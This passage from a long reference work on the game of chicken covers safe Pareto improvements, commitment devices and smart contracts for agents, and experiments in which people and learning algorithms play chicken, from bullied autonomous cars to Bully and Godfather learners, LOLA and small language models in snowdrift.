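Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays 5. Standing firm now gains one point instead of two against a player who yields, and loses five instead of ten against a player who also stands firm. Because both amounts have halved, the choice is the same as before, and in the mixed equilibrium each player still writes "firm" one time in six. The average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83, and the risk of a real crash falls from 2.8% to about 1.2%.

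The players don't have to agree on who would have won. A player who expects to win still expects 5, and one who expects to lose gets 3 instead of 1. If both expect to win, both can sign, even though at least one of them is wrong. If they then clash, each loses 2 instead of 9. They also don't have to reveal what they expect, so neither gains by pretending to be more determined.

The agreement has to leave a clash somewhat dangerous. If it made a clash harmless, both players would write "firm", and the player who had expected to win 5 would not get it.

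### Selling the risk of a crash

Ordinary chicken has no action like conceding. Payments between the players can't produce a safe Pareto improvement in this game, because every crash-free outcome already has the highest combined payoff, so raising one player's payoff would lower the other's. If a win were worth 6 to player 1 but still 5 to player 2, payments could help player 1 without hurting player 2.

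In the symmetric game, Sauerberg and Oesterheld add a payment to an outsider. The players write down their words as before, but they avoid the actual crash whatever they write. If both write "firm", they pay 24 points to whoever holds a certain security. The best combined payoff is 6, so the payment leaves them with −18 in total, or −9 each, the same as if they had crashed. Otherwise the security pays nothing and the players get their usual payoffs.

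The players sell the security beforehand. A buyer who expects the mixed equilibrium thinks it will pay out 24 points once in 36 meetings, so it is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a point. The players split the price, which raises each one's average from 2.67 to 3. A financial loss replaces the real crash, and because it is just as bad for the players, their incentives stay the same.

Selling the security must not change how the players act. They can't commit to anything else before the sale, or they might raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must have no influence over them, and they must not learn the price until afterwards, since the price would reveal what the buyer expects them to do.

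### What the players must be able to enforce

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) applies the same method to two countries in a game of chicken over a newly navigable seaway. Each can send its navy or make an announcement. The agreement needs no payments because it uses lotteries to decide who controls the whole seaway, which is worth more undivided. Courts or the fear of a bad reputation could enforce the agreement, because anyone can check afterwards whether the countries did what the papers and the lottery required. Public random numbers or a cryptographic coin toss can keep the lottery fair.

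In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original, more demanding version, the players hand the game to representatives and agree to give them altered goals. Each side must then verify that the other's representative acts on the new goals, which is possible for some programs but hardly possible for a cabinet of ministers.

Even the simpler version requires strict enforcement. Suppose both players in the chicken example write "firm" and the lottery result requires them to crash. Each could gain ten points by yielding, so the penalty for yielding must exceed ten points. Both would also gain by agreeing to cancel the crash, and if they expected to be able to do so, writing "firm" would be safe. As with Schelling's house buyer and his bet, the agreement needs an enforcer whom the parties can't persuade to release them.

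### Would they play the new game in the same way?

The guarantee assumes that players never choose an action, such as conceding, that is worse than another whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the scale and starting point of each player's payoffs. Both assumptions are standard for ideal players, but a person or a government might behave more boldly when a clash means losing 2 instead of 9.

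In the chicken example, writing "firm" somewhat more often would do little harm. If each player writes it with probability *p*, the average payoff under the agreement is 4 − 6*p*², which stays above the original 2.67 until *p* reaches about 47%, nearly three times the rate in the mixed equilibrium. But an agreement that depends on estimates of *p* is no longer safe in the strict sense, and a player who had expected to win could lose by signing it.

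In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, raises the related concern that agents may make higher demands from the outset if they expect an agreement to soften conflict. Their counterparts would then refuse to take part unless they could see that participation didn't encourage such demands. The group considers how to establish this an open question. It also notes that the theory is incomplete, because showing that an agreement beats the players' default behaviour doesn't show that they should choose it over every alternative.

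The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the chicken example, another agreement would give player 1 two more points in every outcome and player 2 nothing extra, and a third would do the reverse. All three are safe Pareto improvements, so the players may haggle over the extra points as they would have haggled over who yields. If they fail to agree, they are no worse off than if they had never tried.

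Renegotiation programs, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also describes, would build the improvement into the agents. Suppose one program demands half of a prize, another demands 80%, and the second responds to a clash by setting off a doomsday device. If both are renegotiation programs, they still make these demands, but after a clash each proposes a less destructive way to fight, and they adopt it if their proposals match. Against any other kind of program, each behaves as it originally would have, so a rival can't exploit the change.

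Another proposal is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal. The agent starts to care about something its owner doesn't value, and gives in to threats against that thing as readily as to threats against what the owner does value. If the surrogate is slightly easier to threaten, an opponent will threaten it instead, and the owner loses little if the opponent carries out the threat. The agent may have to adopt the goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment, so agents in a commitment race could miss the chance to adopt one.

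### Devices that could bind software

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out automatically when set conditions are met, and anyone can read it beforehand. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form (2017)* connects program equilibrium with smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which can read each other's code.

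A smart contract could carry out much of the agreement in the chicken example. It could collect a deposit from each player, receive their sealed words, reveal them together, run the lottery and transfer the payments. It could not detect whether the cars had crashed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as the main limitation of such contracts. Many agreements depend on facts about the physical world, and a smart contract can't apply them without a reliable digital source for those facts.

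Chan and colleagues also consider older commitment devices that AI agents could use. With escrow, a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to do. An assurance contract binds each participant only if enough others join, as on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Legal contracts rely on the threat of court action, and it isn't clear how reliably AI agents respond to such threats. If a commitment is built into the agent itself, the user can switch it off. A device that works well can also do harm, by binding an agent that has misunderstood its user or by helping a group of agents cooperate at the expense of people outside it.

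Blockchains also give one party an unusual power to read the others. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), most of whom work in the blockchain industry, explain in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that someone has to put users' transactions in order before they become final. That party can see the pending commitments, simulate the results, and insert its own transaction just before or after someone else's. It can also decide who moves first, so it gets the advantages of reading without having to be a follower.

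Hiding the commitments until they are final would remove this advantage, but the players would still need to know that a hidden program does what its owner promised. Cryptographic proofs can establish this without revealing the program. In 2023, Sun and colleagues estimated that such proofs add 10 to 20 times the normal running time for neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Most working systems monitored behaviour and penalised violations afterwards. This takes less computation but gives little protection when a single violation can earn more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite losses of $20 million from commitments that others exploited in this way.

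## Experiments with people

The theory so far assumes that players know the payoffs and work out their best reply. To see what people actually do, experimenters have paid volunteers small sums to play chicken, first against each other and more recently against machines.

### Chicken without a signal

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah ran some of the first experiments on chicken in the 1960s. They had pairs of people play the game many times and varied how bad the crash was. People yielded more often when the crash was worse.

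The mixed equilibrium shifts in the same direction. If a player gains *G* by standing firm against someone who yields, and loses *L* by crashing instead of yielding, then in the mixed equilibrium each player stands firm with probability *G*/(*G* + *L*). With the usual payoffs, *G* = 2 and *L* = 10, so each player stands firm one time in six. A worse crash raises *L* and so lowers this probability.

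Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested the prediction with 192 people, mostly students in Pittsburgh. Both players got 7 points if both yielded and 0 if they crashed. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Here *G* is 2 and *L* is only 3, so players should stand firm 40% of the time and crash in 16% of meetings. Each person played 20 rounds against changing opponents, without outside guidance, and was paid a dollar a point for one of those rounds. They crashed in 15.9% of meetings.

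That average is very close, but the sessions differed. Play settled near the mixed equilibrium in only seven of the 16 sessions. In the other nine, players in one role won more often than players in the other, and in three of those the advantage grew over time.

Other experiments suggest that distinct roles make it more likely that one side stands firm and the other yields. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, people played continuously for periods of 120 seconds and earned money throughout. When all the players belonged to one population, they converged closely on the mixed equilibrium. When the same people were split into two populations, each matched against the other, they moved clearly towards one side standing firm and the other yielding. *Beyond Hawks and Doves* compared players of equal and unequal strength in an extended version of the game, and found that inequality made coordination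 easier. These results fit the theory of the bourgeois rule, under which animals use any visible difference to settle who gives way.

However, people don't always end up with a winner and a loser. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Empirical Relevance of Correlated Equilibrium* that play was close to one of the pure equilibria in some versions of their chicken experiment, but that players colluded in others.

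### When people follow a shared signal

Duffy and Feltovich's subjects also played 20 rounds with a computer as mediator, which privately gave them recommendations they were free to ignore. The experiment tested four sets of odds, each with 48 people. The table compares how often players followed the recommendations with how often their actions would have matched them by chance if they had ignored them and played the mixed equilibrium.

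| What the computer recommends | Players obeyed | Match by chance | Crashes | Average payoff | Payoff if all obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 15.9% | 5.39 | – |
| One stands firm and the other yields, with equal chances | 67% | 50% | 11.3% | 5.65 | 6 |
| Each of the three crash-free outcomes, a third of the time | 73% | 53% | 14.0% | 5.44 | 6.33 |
| A crash 20% of the time, otherwise one winner | 54% | 48% | 19.2% | 5.18 | 4.8 |
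| Both yield 80% of the time, otherwise one winner | 60% | 58% | 16.9% | 5.35 | 6.8 |

The last scheme would pay best if everyone obeyed, but it is not a correlated equilibrium. A player who receives a recommendation to yield knows that the other player has probably received the same one. Standing firm then earns 8 on average, while yielding earns about 6.6. Players learned to ignore these recommendations, which suggests that they weren't following the other recommendations just to please the experimenters.

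The results for the scheme that sometimes recommends a crash fit the theory less well. The scheme is a correlated equilibrium, but if everyone obeyed it, each person would get 4.8, less than the 5.4 of the mixed equilibrium. People mostly disregarded it and earned more than if they had all obeyed. It seems that a signal must leave people better off than they would be without it, as well as make disobedience unprofitable. If drivers often misread a traffic light, they might therefore stop obeying it sooner than the theory predicts.

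Even the fair signal in the second row, which works like a traffic light, achieved less than half of the possible gain. Players told to yield did so 78% of the time, but those told to stand firm did so only 57% of the time. Disobeying either instruction lost money on average. Given how often the others obeyed, a player told to stand firm would average about 7.0 by doing so and 6.1 by yielding, and a player told to yield would average 4.7 by doing so and 3.9 by standing firm. Behaviour differed statistically significantly between the four schemes, but average payoffs did not.

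People who are told to go ahead may hesitate because they doubt that the other player will yield, or because they dislike winning at someone else's expense. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, separated these explanations. In their version of chicken, each player got 39 points if both yielded and 3 if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 9 and the other got 48. The computer recommended mutual yielding a quarter of the time and one winner or the other the rest of the time. If everyone followed the recommendations, each player would average about 31 points, compared with 28.5 if a fair coin toss decided the winner.

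People followed the recommendations about 80% of the time when they played each other. When people played robots that always did so, Cason and Sharma were able to bring about the equilibrium they were aiming for. To test whether this was because people don't mind beating a robot, the experimenters gave the robot's earnings to another person in one condition, and people still followed the recommendations. So the main obstacle between people was doubt about what the other would do. An opponent bound to the shared rule removes that doubt, and here its predictability helps both sides.

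Partners who meet repeatedly may not need a shared signal. *Coordination via correlation* studied the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same thing but disagree about which. Players who kept the same partner often took turns getting their way and were more likely to ignore the signal.

### Commitments seen through noise

Bagwell's theorem implies that a slight chance of misreading a commitment could destroy its value. Huck and Müller tested this with the game described earlier, in which the leader can claim the better outcome by choosing S and the follower does best by copying the leader. Followers saw the leader's choice correctly 100%, 99% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Each group had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds, each with a different person.

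To make the noise believable, the experimenters had the leader write a choice on a sticker, stick it inside an envelope and draw one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower had to respond before opening the envelope.

At first, noise discouraged leaders from choosing S. In the opening round, 15 of 20 chose S when followers could see it perfectly, 13 with 1% noise, and only seven with 10% noise. By the fifth round, 14, 19 and 14 leaders chose S, respectively. Huck and Müller then ran another group with 10% noise for ten rounds. Only three of its 11 leaders chose S in the first round, but nine did in each of the last three rounds.

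Leaders grew bolder because followers trusted the signals. In the noisy games, followers who received a signal of S failed to copy it in 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 8 of 77 (10.4%) when they could see the leader's choice perfectly. Bagwell's argument requires followers to dismiss such signals, and very few did. The published version of Huck and Müller's paper, which covers four levels of signal quality, also found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

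A few results don't fit the standard theory of commitment either. Some leaders gave up their advantage even when followers could see their choices perfectly, which Huck and Müller attribute partly to boredom. Two followers in that group punished leaders who had chosen S, and one kept doing so in every later round. Punishment reduced the follower's payoff from 2.40 German marks to 0.80 and the leader's from 4.80 to 1.60. In chicken, a driver could punish a committed opponent only by crashing.

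In chicken, the first rounds may matter more than the last, because a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel doesn't get several low-risk chances to test whether others will respect a noisy commitment.

### A cautious car and a car that punishes

The clearest experimental evidence that people take advantage of a yielding rule comes from an online driving game. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, had people drive towards a one-lane bridge while a computer-controlled car approached from the other end. Both cars could move forward, stay still or reverse. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way, and each person started closer in half of the 20 rounds. A round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the person took to reach the other side, and ended with no payment after 26 seconds.

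In the control group, the computer's car was always cautious. It waited if it had started further away. If it had started closer, it tried to cross, but backed off the bridge when the person drove on. Cooper and colleagues counted a round as bullying if the person finished first after the car backed off, or if the person blocked the car until time ran out.

The other group met a car that behaved in the same way until someone bullied it. In the next round it took the bridge and crossed slowly, delaying the person. If the person respected the right of way from then on, the car went back to its cautious behaviour. The car's commitment was conditional, a form of tit-for-tat, and people had to discover it by playing.

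#### How to calculate the punishment

A car could deter bullies by blocking the bridge indefinitely, but it would then never get across either. Cooper and colleagues instead looked for the punishment that was best for the car while still keeping the person's payoff low. They called this a Stackelberg punishment. Suppose the car commits to a rule π and the person makes the best reply to it, *b*(π). The car's rule should then

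- maximise *V*<sub>car</sub>(π, *b*(π))
- subject to *V*<sub>person</sub>(π, *b*(π)) ≤ θ

where each *V* is an expected payoff and θ is the most the punisher will let the person earn. Without the cap, this is the ordinary problem of a Stackelberg leader, and the answer in the bridge game is for the car always to take the bridge first. The harshest possible punishment is to block the person for the whole round. Cooper and colleagues set θ at two cents, which makes the car block the person for 18 seconds and then finish crossing. The delay alone takes nine cents from the person's pay.

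The cap would make no difference in the plain game of chicken, where a firm leader already limits the follower to the security level. The bridge allows degrees of punishment because a car can take its turn quickly or slowly.

The researchers simplified the game to find the rule. Each car had four possible positions (at the start, before the bridge, on it and at the finish), and the two moved alternately, up to ten times each. This gives a tree of about 2.6 million situations. The algorithm works backwards from the end and records which pairs of payoffs the car can bring about in each situation.

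1. At the end of the game, the only possible pair is the payoffs the two have earned.
2. Where the car moves, it can have any pair available after one of its moves, or an average of several if it chooses at random.
3. Where the person moves, the car can bring about only those pairs that the person would accept. To find them, the algorithm assumes that the car will make the person's other moves as unattractive as it can.
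4. At the start of the game, the algorithm discards every pair that gives the person more than two cents and picks the best of the rest for the car.

Adding the cap hardly changes the amount of computation, but the method depends on the cars taking turns and on each move having only one possible result. If both cars could move at once, or if chance affected the results, there would probably be no efficient algorithm.

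#### What people did

Cooper and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 18 in the control group and 37 in the other group. About 15% of each group never bullied the car. The two cars behaved identically until a participant first bullied them, so the comparison covers only the people who bullied at least once.

| | Cautious car | Punishing car |
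|---|---|---|
| Bullied once and stopped | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied again | 16 | 17 |

If the punishment had made no difference, a gap this large would have arisen by chance about 16 times in 10,000 (p = 0.0016). One person in the control group explained that the other car was "completely submissive". In that group, 32% called their own driving fair and 91% called the car's driving fair. In the punishing group, 73% thought they had driven fairly, and 85% still thought the car had.

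The experiment shows quite convincingly that people who discover a yielding rule will use it. How well the punishment works is less clear. More than half of the 31 people who were punished bullied the car again, although most of them stopped after a few rounds. With a sample this small, the true share who would try again could be anything from under 40% to over 70%. The control group is even smaller, and its result of 16 out of 16 would occur about one time in 20 if the true rate were 83%.

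The horn is a more serious problem. The punishing car honked while a person was bullying it and throughout the round in which it retaliated, so people may have stopped partly because the honking embarrassed or annoyed them. In the exit survey they mostly said they changed their behaviour because of the delays, but Cooper and colleagues accept that it would take another experiment to separate the effect of the horn from that of the delays. They also noticed that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did, which is the problem Schelling saw in threatening a puppy.

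The game also left out the danger that makes cars yield. The worst result in a round was earning nothing, and even 20 perfect rounds would have paid only $2.60. Each person also met the same car 20 times. Punishment in the next encounter cannot deter a driver who will never meet that car again, unless many cars share a record of who has bullied them. Because the rule responds to what a driver did, it also punishes someone who simply misjudged which car was closer.

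### Exploiting cooperative machines

Everyone in Cooper's experiment faced a machine, so it can't show whether people would have treated a human driver better. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared how people treat humans and machines in several games, including chicken. In chicken, each player got 70 points if both yielded and nothing if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 20 points and the other got 100. A point was worth two cents. All 204 participants in the chicken experiment played only once, half with a person and half with an AI agent. The experimenters described the agent as one under development to reason much as people do, and made it yield as often as people had.

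Of those who played with a person, 69% yielded, compared with 56% of those who played with the machine. The two groups had nearly the same expectations, with 67% expecting the person to yield and 70% expecting the machine to. Among those who expected the other side to yield, 73% yielded to a person and 57% to a machine. People therefore yielded less to the machine because they were more willing to take advantage of its expected cooperation, not because they distrusted it.

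Both groups yielded more often than the theory predicts. With these payoffs *G* is 30 and *L* is 20, so players in the mixed equilibrium would yield only 40% of the time. Against someone who yields 69% of the time, standing firm earns 69 points on average and yielding earns about 55. People who yielded were therefore giving up money, and they gave up less of it to machines. Duffy and Feltovich's players, who had many rounds to learn which choice earned more, came much closer to the equilibrium.

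The evidence for exploitation is weaker in chicken than in the other games. The gap between 69% and 56% is significant in the one-sided test that Karpus and colleagues used (p = 0.025), but would be borderline in a two-sided test. In a later round of experiments, 214 people played chicken with agents that were described differently, and more of them yielded than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to a weaker inclination to exploit and partly to greater general caution, perhaps because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

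The difference was much larger in the trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points each, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while leaving the first with nothing. Once trusted, 75% of second players shared with a person and 34% shared with a machine. The second player already knows that the other has cooperated and risks nothing by exploiting it. The difference may be smaller in chicken because a player who stands firm has to guess what the other will do and might crash. Someone who is sure that a car will brake for them is in nearly the same position as the second player in the trust game.

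Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people just wanted to beat machines. They used the stag hunt, a game in which betraying a cooperative partner leaves the betrayer ahead of the partner but with less money than cooperating would bring. People cooperated almost as often with machines (80%) as with people (86%), so they seem to have exploited machines mostly for the money rather than to win. In another game, people who had taken advantage of a kind partner reported much less guilt if the partner was a machine. Guilt and angry looks normally restrain drivers a little, but they have little effect when the other car is empty.

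This attitude may not be universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, but not chicken, with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 66% of second players shared with a person and 56% with a machine, a difference that could easily be chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 41% and 42%. Those who exploited a machine rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for the Americans in the earlier experiments. The difference between the countries was statistically clear in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

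An earlier experiment, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (de Melo and Terada, 2019), found that participants in both Japan and the United States tended to cooperate less with machines than with people, which also makes it harder to treat Japan as an exception. This bias was smaller when the machine had a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity, and when its facial expressions signalled cooperation, such as joy after both sides had cooperated. How people treat a machine seems to depend on its face and expressions as well as on where they live.

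How people treat a machine also depends on the machine's rule. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, a study of agents based on large language models (LLMs), reports that people cooperated with fair agents as much as with other people, but less with selfish or altruistic ones. An altruistic agent is close to one that always yields. The result agrees with the bridge experiment, in which people behaved better towards a car that was cautious only as long as they were.

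People can expect a machine to cooperate without trusting it with their safety. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, a 2025 survey, asked people how they would behave around manual and automated vehicles. Pedestrians mostly said they would be more careful around automated ones, except in one scenario where they may have expected those vehicles to follow the traffic rules more strictly. The respondents were describing imagined situations, and people may become bolder once they have seen a few automated cars stop.

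### Writing the rule in advance

People also choose the rules that machines follow, and they seem to choose differently when they decide in advance. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) compared people who programmed an autonomous vehicle with people who made the same decisions while driving. The 1,225 participants (a figure from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies) faced a social dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but all do better if everyone cooperates. Those who programmed the vehicle cooperated more, which de Melo and colleagues attribute to the immediate selfish reward being less prominent when people were writing a rule. Participants' personal experience also influenced how they programmed the vehicle.

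*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar effect in groups that had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups succeeded more often when people delegated their decisions to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller when people and agents played in the same group. Participants also expected the agents to contribute less than they did.

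Neither experiment used chicken. If people bring the same cooperative attitude to chicken, they will write rules that yield, and the experiments with machines suggest that others will exploit those rules. Nobody seems to have tested both effects in one experiment, with some people programming cars for chicken and others driving against them.

### Drivers at a junction without priority

Simulator experiments are closer to real driving. In *Confident but incomplete*, Strelau and Deml (2026) studied T-junctions where the only rule is to give way to traffic from the right. If three cars arrive together, two turning left and one going straight on, each has to give way to another, so they can deadlock like the four cars at a crossroads described earlier.

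In the simulator, 31 drivers each met this situation 18 times, twice for every combination of three approach roads and three orders of arrival. In some trials all the cars arrived together, and in others one of the other two cars arrived about two seconds late. Strelau and Deml recorded where the drivers looked as they approached and asked them afterwards how ambiguous the situation had seemed.

Most drivers saw no ambiguity. Many never looked at one of the other two cars before reaching the junction, so they couldn't have noticed the full deadlock. In an earlier study that Strelau and Deml cite, most participants didn't realise that nobody had priority, and they usually gave it to another car, typically the one on the right. In about a quarter of trials they were wrong about where at least one of the other cars was heading.

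So the rule fails here in a way that the theory of deadlock doesn't cover. Each driver has a confident view of who should go, which may conflict with the others', so they don't all recognise the tie and wait for someone to break it. They all stop if each thinks someone else has priority, and may collide if two think they can go. Timing helped in some cases, since drivers coming from the left often went first when the car from the side road arrived late.

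Other research that Strelau and Deml mention found that drivers go first when another car brakes and stop when it pushes forward. They use the other car's movement as a sign of what it will do, much as Huck and Müller's followers relied on imperfect signals. A car that always brakes early at such a junction would therefore usually resolve the deadlock by letting others go first.

The other cars in this experiment followed a script. They slowed down 20 metres before the junction, stopped five metres short and waited for five to ten seconds, so the driver wasn't negotiating with anyone. The sample was also narrow, with 29 men, two women and an average age under 23. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* uses data from an experiment with a person in each car, so both drivers could adapt to each other. Nine fixed pairs merged repeatedly in a simulator that showed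 the road from above, and the drivers could only accelerate or brake. In the model, each driver makes a plan, forms beliefs about the other driver from how the other car moves, and acts when the risk seems too high.

### Small stakes and real collisions

None of these experiments could include a real crash, and participants couldn't get hurt or lose their own money. Duffy and Feltovich's players got nothing for a crash instead of the $3 they would have got for yielding. In Karpus and colleagues' game, the difference between losing and crashing was 40 cents.

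Standing firm is worthwhile only if the other side yields with a probability above *L*/(*G* + *L*), which rises with the size of the loss. That threshold is 60% in Duffy and Feltovich's game and 40% in Karpus and colleagues' game, so a vague impression that the other player is cooperative is enough. If a collision on a real road were 10,000 times as bad as winning is good, a driver would need to be more than 99.99% sure that the other would yield. In the mixed equilibrium, such drivers would crash once in about 100 million meetings, too rarely for any laboratory to observe. The share of people who exploited a machine for a few cents therefore can't be used to estimate how many would do so in traffic.

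Comparisons within an experiment are more useful, because the stakes are the same in both conditions. People bullied a car more persistently when it always gave way than when it retaliated. They were more likely to follow signals that benefited them, and they came to rely on commitments that they could see only imperfectly. Raising the stakes might shrink or remove these differences, and would at least make people more careful, as Rapoport and Chammah's results suggest.

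The gains in the bridge game are also more realistic than the losses. On real roads, drivers who push in save only a few seconds. If a car brakes early and reliably, they may see little risk in pushing in, so the game they think they are playing is much like the one in the laboratory. Most human drivers can't give others 99.99% certainty that they will stop. A machine that comes close to that is safer to share a road with, but standing firm against it could also be worthwhile, even when a crash would be terrible.

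## Experiments between artificial agents

When both players are programs, an experimenter can run thousands of rounds and know exactly which rule each one follows. Long before language models could play games, experiments with simple learning algorithms showed how much a program can lose by adapting to its opponent.

### Bully and Godfather

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) used a mild version of chicken. Each player gets 3 if both yield and 1 if both stand firm. If only one yields, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Yielding therefore guarantees a player at least 1.5 (the security level), which is only half a point more than each player gets when both stand firm.

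Some of the players used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. After each round, the learner adds the payoff it received to nine-tenths of its best estimate for the next round. It then moves its estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards that total. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but one time in ten it picks at random in case its estimates are wrong. One version had no memory, while the other remembered its own last action and kept a separate set of estimates for each possible last action.

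Bully is a fixed rule designed to lead such a learner:

1. For each of its own actions, it works out the opponent's best reply.
2. It picks the action that leaves it best off after that reply.
3. It repeats that action forever.

In chicken, Bully always stands firm, because the opponent's best reply is then to yield, which gives Bully 3.5. If Bully yielded, the opponent's best reply would be to stand firm, and Bully would get 1.5. Bully is a Stackelberg leader that doesn't need to announce its strategy, because the learner playing against it tries both actions, gets 1 from standing firm and 1.5 from yielding, and settles on yielding.

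Godfather makes a conditional commitment instead:

1. It picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels. In chicken, this means that both yield.
2. It plays its own part in the first round.
3. In later rounds, it plays its part if the opponent did so in the round before. Otherwise it takes the action that holds the opponent to its security level, which in chicken means standing firm.

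Each pairing ran for 30,000 rounds, and Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000. Bully got 3.37 against either learner, while the learners got about 1.48. Godfather and the learner with a memory got about 2.95 each. This learner could discover that standing firm lowered its payoff in the next round, because Godfather would then stand firm too.

The learner without a memory couldn't connect the punishment with what it had done a round earlier, yet Godfather still averaged 2.85 against it. The learner went through cycles of a few dozen rounds, in which it yielded for a while, tried standing firm, did well at first, and went back to yielding once the punishments had lowered its estimate of the payoff from standing firm.

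The people who choose these programs are themselves playing a game. The table gives the average payoff of the program in each row. The payoffs for the fixed rules against each other follow from the rules' definitions.

| | Bully | Godfather | Learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bully** | 1 | 1 | 3.37 |
| **Godfather** | 1 | 3 | 2.95 |
| **Learner with memory** | 1.48 | 2.95 | 2.87 |

If the owners can choose only Bully or the learner, they face another game of chicken, in which each wants to send Bully against the other's learner. Littman and Stone describe this as a contest to put off learning until the last possible moment. If the owners can also choose Godfather, both choosing it is another equilibrium, in which each gets 3. But Godfather never gives way to Bully, so the two crash in every round after the first.

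Godfather's threat would be too weak with the payoffs used elsewhere in this reference. An opponent could score 5 by standing firm in one round, score 1 by accepting the punishment in the next, and repeat. It would average 3, the same as if it always yielded. Punishing for two rounds would reduce that average to 7/3, but any punishment is much more dangerous when a crash scores −9.

### Agents that shape each other's learning

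Littman and Stone worked out their two rules in advance, but later researchers wanted programs to discover such strategies on their own. Crandall and Goodrich (2011) argued in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* that most of the best algorithms did badly in some important games because they couldn't make profitable compromises. They thought a learner has to limit its losses and play well against the opponent it expects, but also take calculated risks.

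In opponent shaping, an agent estimates how its own behaviour will change what the other side learns, whereas an ordinary learner treats the other side's behaviour as given. The best-known method is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where ordinary learners ended up defecting. A later method, model-free opponent shaping, treats each whole match against a learner as one move in a longer game.

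In chicken, shaping can turn a learner into something like Bully. Suppose two players each stand firm a quarter of the time, with the usual payoffs, and keep adjusting that probability in whichever direction pays better. An ordinary learner would start to yield more, because its opponent stands firm more than one time in six. A LOLA agent adds up two effects of standing firm more often:

- the direct effect on its own payoff, 2 − 12*q* = −1
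- the benefit of making the other player back down faster, 12η(2 + 12*p*) = 60η

Here *p* is the agent's own probability of standing firm, *q* is the other player's, and η is the size of the other player's learning steps. If η is above 1/60, the agent becomes firmer, and an ordinary learner will give way to it.

When two such agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. If η is above about 0.06, both become firmer until they crash every time. Researchers have since developed versions that account for an opponent that is also trying to shape its opponent's learning.

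### Language models that collide in step

Training gives language models habits that may have little to do with a game's payoffs. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, four small open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models played four games in 19,200 pairings of ten rounds each, and weren't told the number of rounds. In half of the pairings, each agent sent a non-binding one-sentence message before every round.

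One of the four games was snowdrift, another name for chicken. Its payoffs were the usual ones, except that a crash gave each player 0 instead of −9. Lorè and colleagues measured how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced this rate from 63.8% to 18.9% across all four games. In chicken it fell by 51.6 percentage points, from about 74% to 22%.

Without messages, Qwen and Granite nearly always switched actions from one round to the next. In chicken, both agents switched after every round in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs and 526 of 599 Granite pairs. In most of these pairs, the two agents chose the same action each round, so they both yielded in one round and crashed in the next, for an average payoff of 1.5 each. If one agent had started with the other action, they would have taken turns winning and averaged 3.

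The alternation doesn't seem to be a strategy for chicken, because the same two models also alternated in a game where one action is better whatever the other player does. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid repeating their last action, but they didn't test this. An observer could have predicted every move after a few rounds, yet the models kept crashing even though they had the same record of past moves.

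Messages reduced the share of rounds that ended in a crash from 25% to 6% and raised the average payoff from 2.25 to 2.81. They also made Qwen switch less often, but part of this reduction didn't depend on what the messages promised. When Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions from all four games, a message from the partner reduced expected switching by 12.9 points, while a few irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7.4 points. In a version of chicken presented as a social situation, messages made Falcon switch more often.

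A high stability score doesn't mean that agents played well, since two agents that stood firm and crashed in all ten rounds would get a perfect score. The models became steadier mostly by yielding, and both sides yielded in 75% of rounds with messages, up from 48%. Both get a good payoff when both yield, but an opponent that always stood firm would get 5 against either of them. The experiment didn't include such an opponent.

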